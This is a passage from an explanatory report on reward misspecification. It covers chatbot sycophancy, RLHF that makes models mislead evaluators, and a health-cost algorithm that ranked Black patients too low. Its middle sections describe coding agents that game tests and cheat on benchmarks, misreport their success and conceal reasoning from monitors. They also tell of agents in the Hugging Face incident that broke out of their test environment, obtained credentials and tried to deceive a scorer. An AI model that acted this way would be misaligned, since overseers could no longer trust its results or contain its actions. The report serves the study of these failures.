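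That account, from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

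A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Neither signal has changed, and both still contain useful information.

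OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

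The user trial was a weak check because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If flattery raises those ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source.

The two accounts establish what OpenAI changed and when, but they are less conclusive about the cause. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, argued in comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defends the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

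### More convincing, but no more accurate

Controlled experiments can measure approval separately from accuracy if the researchers know the right answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

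For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

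The table compares the evaluators' performance before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

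Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Before training, the question-answering model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent, with better-chosen quotations and more plausible invented evidence. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote, even though training had never used those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

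The evaluators used all three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues ran the same training with actual correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often. The fault therefore lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself.

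This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the evaluators' approval was a better guide to accuracy before training than after it. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the passages were too long to read properly in three minutes. An expert with several hours would catch more of the errors, but people seldom check a chatbot's answer for that long.

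### Flattery in personal advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared language models' responses with people's judgements, because questions about matters such as a quarrel with a friend have no agreed correct answer. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. On average, the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

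Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was set up either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

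Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people whether the advice came from a human or an AI significantly changed these judgements. One possible reason for the effect is that the endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments, trusted the source more, and in the live conversations were 13% more likely to say they would return. A reward model trained on such ratings would give higher scores to replies that took the user's side. As with blurred images, Goodhart's law explains little of this, because the participants preferred flattery before anyone used their ratings as a target.

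The experiments have no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery. The experiments also measured mostly what people said they would do after a single conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. The endorsement rates describe models that their makers have since replaced, so they don't show how the newest chatbots behave.

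### The case for approval training

Designers use human approval because the alternatives are often worse. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the real reward in all eight of their simulated robot tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Reward models have since helped train language models to summarise texts, answer questions and act as general assistants, tasks that are hard for a program to score.

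Hand-written scores for text can fail much more crudely. Wen and colleagues cite a summarization model that was trained on a formula measuring overlap with a reference summary and produced barely readable text. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it wrote until it reached the length limit, usually without giving an answer. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this. Almost any human evaluator would have marked down a reply that gave no answer.

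Gao and colleagues' curves partly support training on approval, because the true reward rises before it falls. A designer who stops training in time has a better model than the one they started with. Approval is also part of the goal for many purposes, since a clear and polite answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same content.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement is real, because companies often use human ratings both to train chatbots and to show that the chatbots have improved. Wen and colleagues point out that this can create an illusion of progress, and that developers who check a few answers themselves can be persuaded like anyone else. The case for approval training is therefore most convincing when someone has measured the results another way, as Christiano and colleagues did with the robots' real rewards.

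### What repairs have achieved

Collecting new comparisons has the clearest benefit, as the Pong agent showed. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the true reward. They derived this from their curve under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

Better evaluators should also help. OpenAI hired a few contractors for its work on summaries instead of relying on an online crowdwork service, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. But giving evaluators more time is not enough on its own. Wen and colleagues used judgements of arguments from people who had no time limit, and training on them still produced the largest rise in the error rate.

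Detecting misleading answers with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, has worked less well. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, whose misleading behaviour had arisen unintentionally, and it did little better than guessing.

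After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good. These measures address the failures it had identified, but its two accounts contain no results showing how well the measures work.

Other designers replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which is cheaper and can read more. Wang and colleagues warn that the chatbot then learns to give answers the judge rates highly, including ones whose flaws the judge misses. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, designers can reward correct answers directly. This removes the incentive to persuade, but the reward covers only what the program checks.

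## Coding agents that satisfy the test instead of the task

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run programs. Companies train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. For code, the reward can come from automated tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and check the output. Programmers already write such tests, and a computer can run them as often as training requires, without human evaluators or a reward model. Engineers also use this approach in mathematics and call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

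Passing the tests is still only a proxy for working code. Suppose a shop wants a function that adds up the prices in a customer's basket, and the only test checks that prices of 2 and 3 come to 5. This program passes:

```
def total(prices):
    if prices == [2, 3]: return 5
    return 0
```

The code charges nothing for any other basket. A second test would expose the fault, but the agent could add a line that returns the expected answer for that test too. Hidden tests are harder to game this way, as long as the agent cannot find them. An agent that can edit the test files can also make them report success while the fault remains, an example Exame (2026) uses to explain reward hacking.

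Either way, the agent changes the test result without improving the code, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

Tests can also contain mistakes. If a test expects the wrong output, a correct program fails it, and only a program that makes an exception for that input can pass every test. Researchers have planted such mistakes to see what models do.

### How often agents game their tasks

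METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that the leading models of the time were reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints METR's comparison of five prompts, none of which came close to stopping the behaviour. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and also when it said that the code would support research on Alzheimer's disease.

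METR's report dealt mainly with one model, OpenAI's o3. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a wider range of models in eight settings, three of which involved coding. They counted an action as a hack if it scored highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it.

Two of the coding settings used programming problems that each had one faulty test. The model had three attempts, and a program that passed every test, including the faulty one, counted as a hack. In the third coding setting, the model had to complete several small tasks, such as summarising an article, but the file for one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article. The other settings included a sales agent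 that could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale, and a customer service agent that could avoid sending angry customers the link for rating its work.

Every leading model gamed some tasks in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, to see whether training was responsible. The rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. On average it quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

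That difference is consistent with models learning to game tests during training, since the training included many coding problems. But some of the rise may be due to greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to game it. The comparison also cannot show whether the models had practised similar hacks in training or had generalised from honest solutions.

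In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer agents in ten kinds of work. They defined cheating as an attempt, successful or not, to violate the expectation of honest work that comes with an assignment. In most tasks they planted a clue that led to improper help, such as another candidate's answer. An agent cheated if it opened that answer, but not if it only noticed the clue. In software engineering, the agent had to repair a fault from a description, and it cheated if it searched for the existing repair.

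| Agent | Cheating in software engineering | Average over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

The average includes a score for sycophancy, which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views. Eight of the nine agents cheated less in software engineering than their average. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing repair, but it cheated in every episode of four other categories. A rate of 0% in software engineering is therefore weak evidence that an agent is honest elsewhere, or even that it doesn't game coding tasks in other ways.

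These figures do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In several tasks, honest work could not succeed. One task asked agents to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checking program rejected the true count. In another, the program approved a piece of writing only if it was nearly identical to a rival candidate's. Phan and colleagues wanted to know what agents do when honest work is difficult, so they made success look possible and let the agents fail. The results also depended on the software around the model. When they replaced Muse Spark's usual agent software with a general-purpose alternative, its average, excluding sycophancy, rose from 42% to 97%.

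Studies of less contrived work also found cheating. Rogero describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software problems. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known answer, instead of working one out, in 63% of the successful solutions. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review. It found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

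### One model, three scores

Cheating also makes it hard to measure a model's capabilities. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this is not how long a model can keep working.

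METR classed behaviour as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts.

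| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

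METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It could not determine this from its own test, although that test was designed to measure capability directly.

### From gamed tests to wider misbehaviour

An experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2025 suggests that learning to game a test can affect a model's behaviour beyond that test. The company trained a model on coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

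Anthropic then tried to remove the misbehaviour by training the model on human feedback. This worked in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks, so anyone who had only chatted with the model might have thought the problem was solved.

A second remedy, called inoculation prompting, was more successful. During training, the instructions tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of the wording. One prompt explains that the training run is meant to find weaknesses in the tests and asks the model to hack whenever it can. Another prompt discourages hacking, warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do it. A model that games the test is obeying the first prompt but disobeying the second, so training with the second prompt rewards disobedience as well as the hack.

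IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that inoculation prompting almost eliminated blatant misbehaviour and that Anthropic already uses it to train Claude. However, inoculation prompting does not repair the faulty tests. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why it works and have found gaps in the protection.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports one such limit. The researchers tried to teach the same lesson through documents instead of a prompt. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. An explicit statement in the prompt may therefore matter more than general beliefs about hacking the model absorbs from text.

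The main objection to the November experiment is that its set-up was artificial. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that the researchers gave the model hints about the available hacks, so it did not have to find them on its own. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to cheat. Anthropic did not consider the resulting models dangerous, because standard safety tests could still detect their behaviour, though it warned that this might change as models improve.

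In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic trained a model in coding environments with known loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. Exame reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests the model also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials. Phan and colleagues add that such agents attacked simulated third-party systems to gain higher rewards. This misbehaviour was more serious than gaming a coding test, but the loopholes were again deliberate, so the same objection applies. Exame stresses that the study does not show that agents in normal use are looking for ways to cheat.

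But by then, real incidents had occurred during companies' own tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several involving its models and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. It is now trying to repair or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour. It says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

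### The Hugging Face incident

The largest of these incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

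OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, and it was running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

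Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. In some of them, the specified weakness did not allow a break-in, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on a task.

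OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without breaking into the software. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they began looking for a general way to deceive the scorer.

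METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. It says the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Fortune (2026) had given a simpler account in July, writing that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's own report calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident.

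Both accounts describe reward hacking, but METR's explains why the agents continued after they had the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did not improve their scores. The agents were pursuing a high score under a rule they had wrongly inferred.

OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident. But reward hacking does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, which a reward for individual success would not directly encourage. OpenAI believes the agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from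 training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.

METR's conclusions about motive rest on the agents' written reasoning and messages. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained records the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

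Human mistakes gave the agents time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The tests resumed a few days later.

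### Is the instruction or the model at fault?

Krakovna and colleagues blamed specification gaming on the way people describe a task. A chess test that Dean Valentine published in September 2026 gives that view some support. An agent plays against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and can access another chess engine on the same computer. According to the prompt, the test measures "your ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". Valentine treated any use of the second engine as cheating.

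In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra. The model used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition of it as doing a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The new prompt still did not forbid using the engine. In all five games with this prompt, Astra read the definition, did not use the engine, and lost.

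Five games are too few to show that the definition always works. If Astra still used the engine in 45% of games, it would play five in a row without the engine about one time in 20. But chance cannot plausibly explain the whole drop from 20 out of 20, and engine use was also lower in later tests of ten games each. When the prompt said "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. With a linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in three out of ten.

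Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Phan and colleagues ran the same test but suspected a different flaw in the prompt. The original wording set an impossible task, because no agent can beat the best chess programs by its own play. When they replaced it with a sentence about playing "other players", engine use fell from 90% to 15% of games for Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. Hoang's prompts kept the unbeatable opponent and still reduced engine use, so the impossible task cannot be the only cause of engine use.

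These results weaken the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original test, but they offer limited reassurance to anyone who relies on such an agent. Hoang tried 41 wordings after seeing what went wrong, but Brendan Long replied in the comments that users need to know, before giving an instruction, that the agent will do what they mean. Phan and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can list every dishonest way to complete a task, and that an interviewer does not have to.

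Explicit reminders not to cheat help some agents much more than others. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, Astra's average cheating score fell from 47% to 3% and Fable's from 46% to 13%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. A reminder to solve the problem independently slightly raised Gemini's cheating score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried forbidding the exact hack that each of their tasks allowed. This almost eliminated invalid sales but made less difference on the programming problems with a faulty test. They expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because designers will not know every hack in advance.

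Ambiguous wording cannot explain every case. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's work and wrote that it should not look, because copying the work would misrepresent its own abilities, but it opened the file in its next step. An agent in the Hugging Face incident likewise wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but cited the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Clearer instructions would have added little, since both agents had stated the objection themselves before going ahead.

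### Closing the loopholes

Rogero finds general agreement that tests that are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking. However, agents may look for other exploits. When Qwen's developers blocked certain commands that gave agents access to known solutions, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning often reveals an intention to cheat, but if training penalises whatever the monitor flags, the model can learn to conceal its reasoning and go on cheating. METR lists OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning among the practices that helped expose GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. It adds that fewer visible problems in a later model could mean that the model has learned to evade detection.

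Letting agents skip tasks addresses a different cause, the pressure to complete an impossible task. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the empty-file setting to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option to skip worked less well when a programming problem had a faulty test, perhaps because a model could still pass by writing an exception for that test.

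## Health-care cost as a stand-in for medical need

An objective can do harm even when the system does what its designers asked without exploiting a loophole. US health systems use software to find patients with complex illnesses who need extra help. One widely used program ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, and its cost predictions were accurate. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked many sick Black patients too low. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented the problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019).

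### How the program chose patients

The extra help included dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. These are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. Measuring that benefit is difficult, because it means comparing a patient's health with and without the help. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers look for a measure of need that software can predict.

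This developer chose to predict total medical spending in the coming year. The program based its predictions on the previous year's insurance claims, which record a patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The program did not use race. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. Doctors considered whether to enrol patients above the 55th percentile.

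US health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides published under SCAN Health Plan's name, gives a figure of 70 million for this program alone.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs, its scores, its training objective, and records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers rarely have this much access to commercial software. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

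### Equal scores, unequal illness

An accurate prediction of cost can still be a poor measure of need, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $3,000 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor, but only $2,000 for people who live far from a clinic or cannot take time off work. Two patients, one from each group, have four illnesses each. The first will cost $12,000 and the second $8,000, and a perfect cost model gives them those scores. If the hospital enrols everyone above $10,000, it takes the first patient and leaves out the second, who is just as ill. The second patient would need six illnesses to get the same score as the first.

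Removing race from the data does not prevent this, because the second patient's past claims already show lower spending. The obstacles that kept that spending low will probably continue, so the prediction of low spending is correct.

The real data show the same pattern. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses could understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

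Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many were getting care later in the course of an illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending. Poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of problems with transport, work and child care. Race can also affect spending directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust between patients and doctors. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

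To estimate how many patients the program had misplaced, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the gap, but a better program might not achieve it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which no program could know in advance.

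### Why ordinary checks found nothing

Developers usually test a prediction by comparing it with what happened, which for this program meant comparing predicted costs with actual costs. The table shows why that test would have reassured them.

| Measure | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Average yearly cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Cost among patients with the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
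| Cost among the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, whatever their race. A check for unequal selection could also have missed the problem. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but nearly 18% of those above the top cut-off, so the program might have appeared to favour them. Their share was too low given how ill they were, but only a check that measured illness could have shown this.

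This is a case of misspecification without specification gaming. The program did not find a trick for raising its score, and patients did not change their behaviour to influence it. The study also does not suggest that cost became a worse guide to illness once hospitals used it to select patients, so Goodhart's law in its original form explains little about this case.

The case resembles the regressional variant because cost reflects access to care as well as illness, so choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs selects partly for good access. But the error is systematic rather than random. Cost understates one group's need relative to that of other patients, which makes the ranking itself wrong. Discounting every high score by the same proportion would leave the same patients at the top.

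### Choosing what to predict

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. People choose the label, often before training begins, and that choice is part of choosing the objective.

The developer had reasons to choose cost. Insurers already record it precisely, and one purpose of the extra care is to save money. Cost was also the standard choice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison.

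The extra care works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A developer could therefore instead predict only the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, or predict illness directly.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, one on each of these labels and one on total cost. They trained all three the same way, without using race, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

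| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The choice of label still nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, a difference those measures did not show. The patients found by the model trained on illness accounted for less of the total spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find its most expensive patients would still choose the first model.

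None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from extra care. They all depend on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The illness label also relies partly on diagnoses, so it could still miss people who rarely see a doctor.

Similar problems can arise wherever records reflect more than what a decision-maker wants to know. Obermeyer and colleagues mention programs that predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look, and hiring programs that predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice.

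### Could doctors correct the scores?

The program did not make every enrolment decision, so doctors had a chance to correct it. Of the patients they and the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To measure the effect of human judgement, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated choosing at random among patients with similar scores, keeping the real enrolment rate at each score. In the simulation, 18.3% of enrolled patients were Black. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in their own test.

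Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score, instead of choosing at random, would have raised the share to 26.9%. Besides the score, the doctors received information from patients' health records and insurance claims. But other factors also affected enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended, so the comparison does not measure the doctors' judgement alone.

### What happened after the discovery

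After completing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 illnesses, a reduction of 84%. Because they kept the same type of data and the same training method, this is good evidence that the original label caused most of the problem. The test used existing records, so it does not show what happened to patients. At the time of publication, they were still working on improvements for a future version.

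The study also reached regulators. In 2020 it featured in PrivacyCon, a conference held by the US Federal Trade Commission.

Researchers disagree about the best general remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that developers need only better labels, not a new statistical technique. Kusner and Loftus responded to the case in *Nature* in February 2020 by calling on developers to build causal models, which represent how one thing affects another (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). Such a model could include access to care as a separate influence on cost, even if nobody had measured it directly.

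This would address the possibility that diagnoses also depend on access to care. But Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same data, so developers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. Changing the label is simpler, and in the manufacturer's test it removed most of the measured gap. Kusner and Loftus add that some decisions should not be automated at all.

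### Writing human values into the loss

Even when a model is trained on the right label, some of its mistakes do more harm than others. A missed case of pneumonia can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually means inconvenience and further tests. Ordinary training does not account for this difference. An obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for missed cases, so that the loss reflects what doctors care about.

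In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy and found that it can backfire. They trained networks on 91,324 single-label chest X-rays to identify diseases. They trained some networks with a loss that gave one disease 99 times as much weight as any other label. They trained others with the ordinary loss and applied the same weights to the predictions afterwards.

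The second method is easiest to follow with only two possibilities, pneumonia or no pneumonia. If the network estimates the probability of pneumonia as q, the adjusted value is

adjusted value = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

For an X-ray with a 2% chance of pneumonia, this gives 67%, so the system reports pneumonia. That is the right decision if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Reporting no pneumonia then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 99, or 1.98, while reporting it has an expected loss of 0.98. With this weighting, reporting pneumonia has the lower expected loss whenever its probability is above 1%.

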